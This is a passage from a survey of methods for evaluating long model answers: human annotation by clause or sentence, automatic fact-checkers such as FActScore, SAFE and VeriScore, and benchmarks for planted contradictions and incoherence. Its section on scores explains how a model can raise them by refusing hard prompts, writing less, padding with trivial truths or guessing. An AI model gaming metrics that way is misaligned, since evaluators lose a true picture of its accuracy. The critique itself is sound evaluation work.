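The best-known test is *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). It first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of them. Of the 44 that did, 37 collected judgments of whole summaries. *LongEval* then compared judging whole summaries with judging one clause at a time.

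The 120 summaries covered either science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset or biomedical articles from PubMed. Both kinds averaged a little over 200 words. Annotators judged whether each clause was faithful to the source, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses. Three people judged each summary with each method. The table gives the average standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale.

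| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging many judgments, which reduces the spread of scores even when the judgments are worthless. If annotators flipped a coin for each of 25 clauses, the standard deviation of their scores would be 10 points, lower than any of the whole-summary figures. The SQuALITY comparison is also uneven, because its whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study with different annotators.

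A separate test gives better evidence that the clause judgments were sound. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in half of 100 summaries, and annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. Highlighting the relevant source sentences for them made almost no difference. The clause scores also ranked the summarization systems in the same order as the whole-summary scores did, with narrower margins of error.

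Krishna and colleagues studied only faithfulness and warned that their results might not extend to qualities such as coherence. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on other qualities in *CQA-Eval*. They hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions, each written by doctors, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B. The answers were short, averaging 106 to 170 tokens depending on the writer. The physicians rated each answer as a whole and up to six of its sentences separately. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

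| Quality | Agreement on the whole answer | Agreement on sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medically correct | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Sentence ratings helped with correctness but did much worse on relevance. A physician can check one statement about a drug against medical knowledge, but whether the statement is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Risks are difficult to rate in either format because the physician has to think of warnings the answer left out. Coherence is probably also hard to rate sentence by sentence, since it depends on how sentences connect, but the study didn't test it.

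The gain in correctness may also be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of categories and ignores how common each label is. With three categories, a value of 0.90 means about 93% raw agreement. If each physician called 95% of sentences correct, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.3.

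The format affected agreement and also moved the doctors' answers from last place to first for correctness. Rated as wholes, the doctors' answers averaged 0.78, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models. Rated by sentence, they averaged 0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The doctors wrote the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers confused length and elaboration with correctness, which fits the length bias in preference data. The physicians rating whole answers may also have penalized the doctors' answers for leaving out something important, which sentence ratings would miss.

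### What marking costs

| Study | Task | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Mark errors in one answer | 6 |
| | Compare four answers in pairs, six choices | 6 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Mark two answers, give reasons and choose | 7.6 |
| | Choose between two answers | 7.0 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Rate up to six sentences of one answer | 7.7 |
| | Rate one answer as a whole | 4.0 |
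| Sachdeva and colleagues | Mark two answers, justify each mark and choose | 15–20 |

These studies suggest very different amounts of extra time and money. Wu and colleagues paid an average of $1.65 per question whether annotators marked one answer or compared four. Bologna and colleagues' physicians took almost twice as long to rate sentences as to rate whole answers. They found rating sentences more demanding but less frustrating, and were no more confident in their ratings.

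CH-Wang and colleagues report that marking added only 9% to the time per pair, which rose from 419 seconds to 455. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked almost four reasons for each, which can't be done in 36 seconds, so they must have made part of their choice while marking. An annotator who has just listed the faults of two answers needs little extra time to decide which is better. Each pair also came with a difficult question and a source document, so reading would take up much of the time with or without marking. The researchers excluded unusually long times, which they attributed to breaks and distractions.

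Written justifications cost more. Sachdeva and colleagues spent £3,000 on 698 questions, or about £4.30 each. *LFQA-E* (2024) paid $2 per question, which covered four to six plain comparisons. Its annotators marked nothing in the answers, yet reached a kappa of about 0.65, well above CH-Wang and colleagues' 0.47. They had a reference text to judge against and a narrower task, picking the more informative and complete answer. They had also practised on 35 examples until they reached 90% consistency. If a developer only needs reliable choices, a clearer question and some training may be a better use of money than passage labels.

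### Choosing which sentences to label

Annotators can save time by labelling only some of the sentences. Krishna and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets from their clause labels. With half the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the full ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%, compared with the 41% expected from halving the number of independent labels. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the PubMed scores varied more than ratings of the whole summary did, so labelling smaller units no longer reduced variation.

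Bologna and colleagues found that ratings from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings from six. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the three sentences are among the six, so the correlation would be about 0.71 even if every label were a coin flip. Krishna and colleagues' result is more convincing because the equivalent figure for Kendall's tau is about 0.5.

Random samples also miss rare faults. A random half of answer B's sentences includes the insult 50% of the time and both sentences of the contradiction only 24% of the time, though an annotator who reads the whole answer can mark the contradiction as long as sentence 27 is in the sample. Krishna and colleagues noted this risk but thought it minor because the summarizers they tested made many errors. The risk matters more for newer models that make fewer errors.

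To estimate how often a model makes errors, it also matters how the labels are spread over answers. Because errors tend to come together, another label from the same answer usually reveals less than a label from a new one. Survey statisticians measure this with a within-answer correlation, which is 0 if sentences from the same answer are no more alike than sentences from different answers, and 1 if they always get the same label. With m labels from each answer, the number of labels has to be divided by

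1 + (m − 1) × correlation

to find how many independent labels they are worth. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and a developer can afford 400 labels.

| Plan | Divide by | Worth | Standard error if 10% of sentences are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 sentences from each of 20 answers | 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 | 83 labels | 3.3 points |
| 4 sentences from each of 100 answers | 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 250 labels | 1.9 points |

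The second plan gives three times as much information from the same number of labels, but not necessarily more for the same money, because the annotator has to read 100 answers instead of 20, along with any source documents. In Krishna and colleagues' test with planted errors, the median time per clause was 41 seconds overall but 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary, when the annotator was still getting to know a story of about 5,000 words. At those speeds, the first plan would take about 4.6 hours and the second about 12.8. Each independent label's worth of information would then take almost as long under the second plan (about 185 seconds) as under the first (about 200). Bologna and colleagues assume that rating three sentences takes half as long as rating six, which is doubtful given this initial reading time.

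The best number of labels per answer therefore depends on how long the reading takes:

m = √((reading time / time per label) × (1 − correlation) / correlation)

If an answer takes 5 minutes to read, each label takes 30 seconds and the correlation is 0.2, the best plan for estimating a model's overall error rate is to label √(10 × 4), or about 6, sentences per answer. This plan would work poorly for collecting feedback on particular answers, since 6 random sentences from answer B would miss the insult 80% of the time.

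## How are false statements in a long answer found and counted?

An annotator can only highlight errors they notice, and someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened won't notice that an answer gives the wrong year. Fact-checkers therefore break an answer into claims and look for evidence on each one. Language models now do most of this work because a long answer can contain dozens of claims and a research report hundreds.

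### From a sentence to a score

Suppose sentence 7 of answer A reads, "When the river flooded, it cut the journey to market from a day to an hour, which made the town rich, and it is still the county's loveliest bridge." Every checkable claim in that sentence is true, but an automatic checker can still count the sentence against the answer.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
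| Split the sentence into claims | Four claims: the shorter journey, the town's wealth, the link between them, the bridge's beauty | The link disappears |
| Make each claim intelligible alone | "It" becomes the bridge's name, and the flood stays attached to the journey time | The flood drops out, which leaves a false claim about journeys in general |
| Drop what nobody can check | The claim about beauty goes | The beauty stays and counts as an error, or the town's wealth goes too |
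| Find evidence | A search finds a local history | The search finds another bridge of the same name |
| Label each claim | The three remaining claims are supported | The page doesn't mention floods, so a true claim counts as unsupported |
| Combine the labels | One score for the answer | The source of the town's wealth counts no more than a trivial detail |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, measured how often the early steps fail. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE, a fact-checker from Google DeepMind, had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. About 13% of the claims were incomplete. Half of these had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% only if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition. Another 38% of the incomplete claims left it unclear who or what they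 were about. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer and lost 1.2 causal or temporal links.

Claims taken from simpler text have fewer problems. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from answers about people, science and geography. Only one misstated the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without their context.

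Liu and colleagues use three language models to look for incomplete claims and lost links, then have a model repair them. Individual models agreed poorly with the annotators (average kappa 0.33), but combining the problems flagged by all three caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the lost links. This also combines their false alarms, which the researchers accept because a rewritten claim can still be correct.

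Splitting claims isn't always worth the risk. *TriQua* (2026) tested checkers on short claims that came with their evidence, and checking each claim whole gave the best overall results. Splitting can help more when the checker must search for evidence, because a narrow claim makes a more precise query.

An "unsupported" label also doesn't mean that a claim is false. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators judged 320 claims using Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%. The annotators could not settle the other 42%, usually because the results didn't mention part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. The paper's checker, VeriScore, labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so its error counts include many true statements that are hard to look up.

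### What the scores reward

FActScore (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) is the percentage of claims in an answer that a chosen source supports, averaged over the prompts that the model answers. A model can raise its score by writing less, since a one-sentence history of the bridge would score 100% if the sentence were true. Refusing difficult prompts also helps, because refusals don't count. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia, but it declined to write 14% of those requested.

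SAFE's score, F1@K, also rewards an answer for the number of supported claims, up to a target K:

precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = supported claims / K, or 1 if the answer reaches K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is 0.70.

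Padding raises this score quickly. For answers that haven't reached K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2 × supported claims / (all claims + K)

which gives 80/114 here. If the answer added 24 trivial truths, such as that bridges cross things and that 1878 is a year, the score would rise to 128/138, or 0.93. Guessing can help too. Below K, an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score, which is 35% in this example. If the model added 20 guesses and 8 of them were right, the score would rise from 0.70 to 0.72, although the answer would contain 12 more unsupported claims.

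The extraction step can also pad the list of claims. Song and colleagues' annotators found that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and had split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims: that it was a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. This splitting gives an answer credit four times for one piece of information if it is correct, and may penalize the answer several times if it is wrong.

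The score depends heavily on K. The answer with 40 supported claims would score 0.89 if K were 40 or less. VeriScore uses F1@K but sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce for a type of prompt. This ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics introduced with SAFE. A model's score therefore depends on how many claims the other models make. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5, compared with 56.0 for an earlier version. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer version writing about 9 sentences per answer instead of 16. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model and K set to the median number of supported claims.

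Liu and colleagues replaced K with a list of facts for each of 1,096 prompts, and measured recall as the share of the list that an answer covers. Trivial truths no longer raise recall, because they aren't on the list. The facts for 447 prompts from Reddit came from highly rated human answers. The facts for the rest came from four language models' answers and were checked against web pages. If none of the four models mentioned the flood that destroyed the earlier bridge, an answer could omit it without lowering its recall.

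### How people tested the early checkers

The original tests of FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore involved models from 2022 to 2024, so the results are dated, but later work still relies on these tools.

Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, a system that searches the web, against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. Where two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims. The researchers then built an automatic checker and reported an error below 2%. This error is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrong labels on individual claims can cancel out. Labelling claims at random would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points. No version of the checker came within 2 points of the human score for all three systems. The version that did best on InstructGPT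 and ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for Perplexity.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When 100 of the disagreements were re-examined, SAFE was right in 76. If both sides were right wherever they agreed, SAFE judged at most 93% of the claims correctly and the annotators at most 79%. Nobody re-examined the agreements, so any mistakes that both made went undetected. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker. Song and colleagues point out that the test used only FActScore's biographies, whose annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, whereas SAFE searched the web, so the annotators may also have had less information.

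Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. They were instructed to prefer lists with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. Each person also checked the same 50 claims against search results, and all three agreed on the label for 82% of them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, later tested FActScore, SAFE and their own checker, BAFE, against three annotators with full internet access, using 786 claims from biographies. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support.

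| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

These are raw percentages, so they depend on how many of the claims were true. If the biographies were as accurate as those GPT-4o wrote for the same study, labelling every claim "supported" would have matched the annotators about as often as BAFE did.

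Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to measure how accuracy changes with length. In GPT-4o's biographies, 94.5% of claims were supported at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. For other topics, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Early mistakes did not seem to cause the decline, since the rest of a biography was no less accurate when the researchers put a false birth date in the first sentence. They conclude that the model states its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. A difference in precision between two models can therefore partly reflect which one wrote more.

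### Checking research reports

Biographies suit automatic checkers because, for most claims in a biography, some page says the same thing in similar words. Claims in a research report are harder to check because they often combine several sources, and some depend on details deep inside a paper.

One approach is to check the citations. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has a language model rate whether each cited source supports its claim fully, partly or not at all. This measures faithfulness to the sources rather than factuality, and it doesn't check claims without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead has a model search for its own evidence and label each statement right, wrong or unknown.

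*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested both experts and automatic checkers on such reports. The experts were PhD-level researchers who checked reports on questions from their own speciality. Some claims with known answers were hidden among the rest, and the experts labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were sentences with a planted error, such as an overgeneralization or a reversed cause and effect. The figure therefore mostly shows that experts often missed planted errors, and their accuracy on ordinary claims may have been better.

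Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds. In each round, the experts read an automatic checker's verdict and reasons, then decided whether to change their label. In the first of these rounds, experts who followed the checker corrected a wrong label on 22% of the hidden claims and replaced a correct label with a wrong one on 3%. The resulting benchmark has 944 claims and took more than 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim.

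The table shows how well automatic checkers matched the final labels on the 621 test claims.

| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
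| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |

Judging by the published counts, about 60% of the test claims were supported, so labeling every claim supported would have scored higher than SAFE and VeriScore. Both rely on the short extracts that a search engine displays, and tend to label a claim unsupported when the extracts don't settle it. SAFE correctly labeled only 41% of the supported claims, and VeriScore 37%. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, summarizes whole documents and then asks about details the summaries leave out. Checking a report with 300 claims using DeepFact-Eval and GPT-4.1 would cost about $350 one claim at a time, or about $63 in groups of ten.

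DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage, because the experts had revised the labels after reading its arguments in two of the three rounds. It did well on other datasets too, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Huang and colleagues re-examined only the disagreements and raised the estimate to 94.7%. As with SAFE, this method could only raise the checker's score.

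Some disagreements have no right answer. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, experts reached an alpha of only 0.39 when judging whether claims were true. Their written reasons show that they mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how strictly to judge the wording. For example, experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence is needed to say that "most states" openly criticized the structure of the UN Security Council. The AI judge's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on the two labels, was 0.69.

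### Claims or spans?

A claim such as "the bridge opened in 1887" is easier to verify than a span such as "1887", which can't be looked up on its own. But a span shows exactly which words are wrong, while the wording of a claim rewritten to stand alone may not appear anywhere in the answer.

Developers can map a claim back to its text in several ways. VeriScore extracts claims from one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences as context, so each claim can be labelled with its sentence number. *EAVer* (2026) instructs its model to copy claims word for word, so a program can find them with an ordinary text search. Because a copied claim may contain an unexplained "it", the model also records the main person or thing the claim is about. EAVer saves money by looking up a claim only when the model's confidence in it is low, so it never checks false claims that the model makes with high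 confidence. Huang and colleagues avoid extraction errors by treating whole sentences as claims, and they count a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is.

None of these methods picks out the wrong year within a claim, so an annotator or another model still has to find the faulty words. Error counts can also differ between claims and spans. If an extractor takes "the bridge opened in 1887" and "the bridge replaced a ferry in 1887" from sentence 6, the wrong year is counted as two false claims but only one span.

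In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark spans directly in 4,000 Arabic answers, all by the 9-billion-parameter model Fanar. The experts found errors in 1,789 answers and marked 2,419 spans, explaining each in writing. The rule was to mark the shortest passage that fully identifies the error. If an answer got the main point right but cited the wrong verse of the Qur'an, the annotator marked only the citation. If the whole answer was nonsense, the annotator marked all of it.

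Spans are convenient for training because they mark words that the model wrote. They can be used as rewards, which a later section covers, or to train a token-level detector, a model that estimates for each token the probability p that it belongs to a false passage. Tokens inside the spans are labelled 1 and all others 0. The loss is −log p for a token labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a token labelled 0, so the detector learns to give high probabilities only to the marked words.

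Because false tokens are rare, simple accuracy overstates how well such a detector works, just as raw agreement overstates how well annotators agree. Researchers therefore measure how much the flagged text overlaps with the annotator's spans. If the annotator marked "1887" and the detector flagged "in 1887", the detector found all four marked characters, so its recall is 1. Only 4 of the 7 characters it flagged (counting the space) were correct, so its precision is 0.57. A fair test also needs new questions, and answers from models that the detector didn't see in training, because it might otherwise learn patterns specific to one model.

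*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test in Arabic, though only for whole answers. Teams built detectors that had at most 13 billion parameters and could not search for evidence. The best scored 0.772 on new questions and 0.767 on new questions answered by new models. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would give 0.5. The task was made harder because some of the questions came from a dataset whose developers had selected them for reliably causing errors. Locating the error within an answer would be harder still. A detector that doesn't know a date and can't look it up can't tell a wrong year from a right one.

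### What a list of true claims can hide

Even a checker that judged every statement correctly would miss misleading omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which almost everything is accurate. It describes her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's reign but omits how she returned to the succession and became queen. FActScore cannot penalize this omission. Checking the biography against a reference list, as Liu and colleagues do, could catch it if the list included the missing fact.

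Misleading emphasis is harder to capture. A history of a bridge could devote ten sentences to a minor accident and one to a century of safe use, and a reader would think the bridge was dangerous. Every claim would be true, and extracting the claims would not record how much space each subject received. Selective use of sources has a similar effect in research reports. A claim may match its cited paper while most other papers disagree, so Huang and colleagues check claims against the wider literature.

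An answer can also draw a false conclusion from true claims. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm that he won and that he had the reputation, but neither fact shows that the victory had this effect. If the extractor drops the causal link, nobody checks it. If the link becomes a separate claim, as Liu and colleagues recommend, the checker needs a source that discusses it, and search extracts rarely include one. The checker may then label a sound conclusion unsupported along with the false ones.

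## How are incoherence and contradiction marked?

Checking claims one at a time can also miss contradictions. In answer B, the bridge closes in 1962 (sentence 4) but carries traffic in 1970 (sentence 27). A reader who saw only one of these sentences would have no reason to object to it.

*TVIR* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write research reports, defines statements as contradictory if they cannot all be true and the report offers no explanation, condition or update that resolves the conflict.

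### Linking two passages

A linked annotation stores both of the conflicting passages and usually a reason. Conflicting passages are hard to find because a text with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 435 for 30 sentences and 19,900 for 200. Some contradictions involve three sentences, and a 30-sentence text has 4,060 possible triples. For example, if a history says that a bridge opened in 1878, stood for 60 years and collapsed in 1962, any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three.

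To train on two linked passages, a developer has to decide which one to penalise. The later one is the natural choice, because there was nothing to contradict when the model wrote sentence 4. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule for fiction and treats the earlier text as correct. But in a factual answer, the earlier sentence may be the false one. If the bridge really closed in 1972, penalising sentence 27 would teach the model to stay consistent with its own mistake, and penalising both sentences would punish a true one. If the bridge closed in 1962 and reopened in 1968, both sentences are true, and the fault is that the text doesn't mention the reopening between them. A developer can check the facts before choosing, but only if the annotation has kept both passages.

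### Three early coherence schemes

Coherence is broader than consistency, and annotators need categories to describe what has gone wrong. Three schemes from 2021 to 2023 provide such categories. Their error rates are outdated because they come from old models, but the difficulties annotators had are probably still relevant.

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCARECROW, which has ten labels for problems in machine-written text, including repetition, self-contradiction and "incoherent", which covers confusing text that fits no other language category. For repetition, annotators marked the earlier passage as well as the later one. Ten crowdworkers marked each text, which was a single paragraph of news 80 to 145 tokens long. The workers had passed a test after paid training, but each still found only a small part of what the others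 found.

| Label | Worker: precision | Worker: recall | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contradiction | 51% | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| Incoherent | 69% | 15% | 59% | 34% |
| Repetition | 88% | 35% | 23% | 82% |

The table compares one worker with the combined marks of the other nine, and a trained classifier with the combined marks of all ten. Recall is a harsh measure here because it counts everything that any of the other workers marked, including their mistakes. The classifier found more of the marked text than a single worker did, but 92% of the text it flagged as self-contradictory was not marked that way by any of the ten workers.

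In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) studied summaries of books and films that averaged 35 to 40 sentences. Three crowdworkers annotated each summary, a few sentences at a time. For inconsistencies and repetitions, they also selected the earlier passage that was contradicted or repeated. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for agreement on which words to mark. The experts are three of the researchers.

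| Coherence error | Example | Crowdworkers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New character without an introduction | Mr. Lorry appears, and the reader doesn't know who he is | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Abrupt change of scene | A treason trial interrupts a daughter's search for her father | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Unexplained event or object | The first mention of a husband's suicide assumes that the reader knows about it | 0.22 | 0.39 |
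| Inconsistency | A passage contradicts an earlier one | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The last two rows don't count small differences in where overlapping highlights start and stop as disagreement. Without that adjustment, the crowdworkers' agreement on inconsistencies was only 0.13.

Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a sentence contained any coherence error (0.59 for crowdworkers). When three workers rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, their alpha was 0.19. These ratings correlated more closely with grammar and other language errors than with coherence errors. The comparison favours sentence labels, but much of their agreement probably comes from missing introductions, which were very common and easy to spot.

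Goyal and colleagues trained a model on the annotations. It found 81% of the text marked for missing introductions, while an individual annotator found 71%. Overall, the model did about as well as people on the first three errors in the table but worse on inconsistencies. The researchers attribute the weaker result to a shortage of training examples.

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had annotators read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, highlight anything confusing and write a question about it. They could link two passages that contributed to the same problem. The researchers sorted the 1,193 marks into eight types:

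- a person or thing, an event or a reason that the summary doesn't explain (three types)
- a sudden jump
- a detail that doesn't matter to the plot
- a repetition
- an inconsistency
- a language error

In one inconsistency, a man's mother marries his brother. Inconsistencies occurred in only about 1% of sentences.

Only one person annotated each summary, so the study has no agreement coefficient. A second annotator later reviewed each mark with its question and agreed that the passage was confusing in 80% of cases. For marks made by GPT-4, which was prompted with the eight types and some examples, the figure was 78%. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the question can make a passage seem confusing. The test also measures only precision, and nobody checked how many problems the annotators or GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 was given the whole summary but judged one sentence at a time, and it couldn't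 link two passages as the annotators could.

The BooookScore of a summary is the percentage of its sentences without a marked error. Two ways of producing summaries scored 82.1 and 89.4 based on the annotators' marks, and 82.4 and 90.8 based on GPT-4's. The scores are close, although GPT-4 was more sensitive to omissions and less sensitive to repetition. The higher-scoring summaries won only 54% of overall comparisons and lost 44%, because the others contained more detail, which mattered more to some annotators.

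### What a second reader can settle

Two careful readers can disagree about coherence without either being wrong. One summary in SNaC says that Gabriel Oak's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, and one of three annotators marked this as needing an explanation. The other two may have guessed a reason or not cared. Coherence is also a matter of degree, since a jump that confuses a newcomer may be easy for a specialist to follow.

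Connecting words don't show that a passage is coherent either. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes an AI-written report that turns abruptly from the risks of a decision to its long-term career benefits. Phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" make the passage read smoothly, but the report never weighs the risks against the benefits. A grader who looks for connecting words would approve of the passage. Wu and colleagues avoided some of these judgments by training one reward on irrelevance, repetition and incoherence together.

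Contradiction is usually easier to settle than incoherence, because an annotator can quote both passages and anyone can check whether they conflict. In *LegalWiz* (2025), which used synthetic legal documents, agreement on contradictions within a document reached a kappa of 0.91. Agreement on inconsistencies in SNaC was therefore probably low more because they are hard to find than because they are hard to judge. The contradictions in *LegalWiz* may also be unusually clear because they are synthetic.

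Some contradictions depend on what the reader already believes. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) mentions *Citizen Kane*, in which reporters investigate the dying word of a man who died alone. No two sentences conflict until the reader infers that nobody could have heard him. Fiction can also contain deliberate contradictions, for example when a narrator lies, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts these as errors.

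### Planting contradictions in stories

To measure how many contradictions people and models find in a text, researchers need to know where the contradictions are. Sclar and colleagues put contradictions into human-written short stories. A language model picked a fact from the first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a bridge might be closed in the first act, but carts cross it in the later acts.

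A proposed error went to human checkers only if GPT-4o, when shown the altered lines, recognised it in at least four of five attempts. This removed failed edits, but it may also have removed the subtlest contradictions. At least three people then checked each remaining error. The researchers kept 207 altered stories and added 207 unaltered ones.

The table shows how often people and models answered correctly. To get credit for locating the error in an altered story, they had to name at least one sentence containing it and one sentence that it contradicted. For an unaltered story, answering "no error" was enough.

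| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: with location | Longer stories: error or not | Longer stories: with location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English students | 76% | 68% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| Comparing every pair of sentences | 53% | 4% | 48% | 0% |
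| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

The short stories averaged 731 words and the longer ones 2,703. On the longer stories, even o1 barely beat a program that always answers "no error". The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do much better. The nine students read a sample of 50 short stories, and the study didn't test people on the longer ones.

People and models made different mistakes. The students' main mistake was overlooking details. They found only 64% of the errors, but 84% of the stories they flagged contained one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 83% of the errors, but only 73% of the stories it flagged contained one. In one folk tale, a man scares off trolls by claiming that a traveller's bear still lives under his stove. A version of Claude with an extra checking step mistook this bluff for a contradiction. But some of the models' apparent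 false alarms were real errors. Annotators reviewed 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in unaltered stories and accepted 8, and the researchers removed those cases from the scores.

The researchers compared every pair of sentences using an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. This failed because false alarms add up, and the model flagged nearly every story, altered or not. If such a model wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of pairs, it would raise about four false alarms in a 30-sentence text and 199 in a 200-sentence text. Two sentences can also seem to conflict when the text between them explains the change.

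Li and colleagues' benchmark, ConStory-Bench, uses much longer stories, with 2,000 prompts that each ask for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Its automatic checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts contradictions into 19 types and records each one as a pair of quotations with a reason. To test the checker, they had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error.

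Two professional web novelists found far fewer. The paper gives their detection rate as 17.1% in one place and 13.9% in another. But each finished all 200 stories within two days, at $1 per story. At eight hours a day, that is less than five minutes per story, so the result shows little about what a careful reader could find.

The checker's counts for newer models should also be read with caution. It reported 0.09 contradictions per story for GPT-5 with reasoning and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with stories from both models averaging about 9,000 words. In the test with planted errors, it made 72 reports, or 0.36 per story, that didn't match any planted error. Some of these may have been real mistakes by the model that wrote the stories, but if most were false alarms, false alarms could account for much of what the checker reports for a good model.

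### Length and distance

Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions in a story grew approximately in proportion to its length. If every pair of sentences were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the number. The true increase may be steeper than the measured one if the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

They also measured the distance between the two passages as a share of the story's length. The average was 31% for contradictions about geography, 30% for dates (2,700 words in a 9,000-word story) and 24% for quantities, but only 5% for confusions about who is narrating. Two points picked at random are a third of the story apart on average, so contradictions about places and dates are almost as far apart as chance would produce. Answer B's contradiction spans 23 of its 30 sentences, or 77%. The averages include only contradictions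 that the checker found, and the most distant ones may be the easiest to miss.

The distance between conflicting statements may not be the main difficulty for models. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested whether models notice conflicts in sets of documents retrieved to answer a question. Most did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart. The models did worst on contradictions within a single document, with accuracy between 0.6% and 45.6%.

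### Narrowing the search

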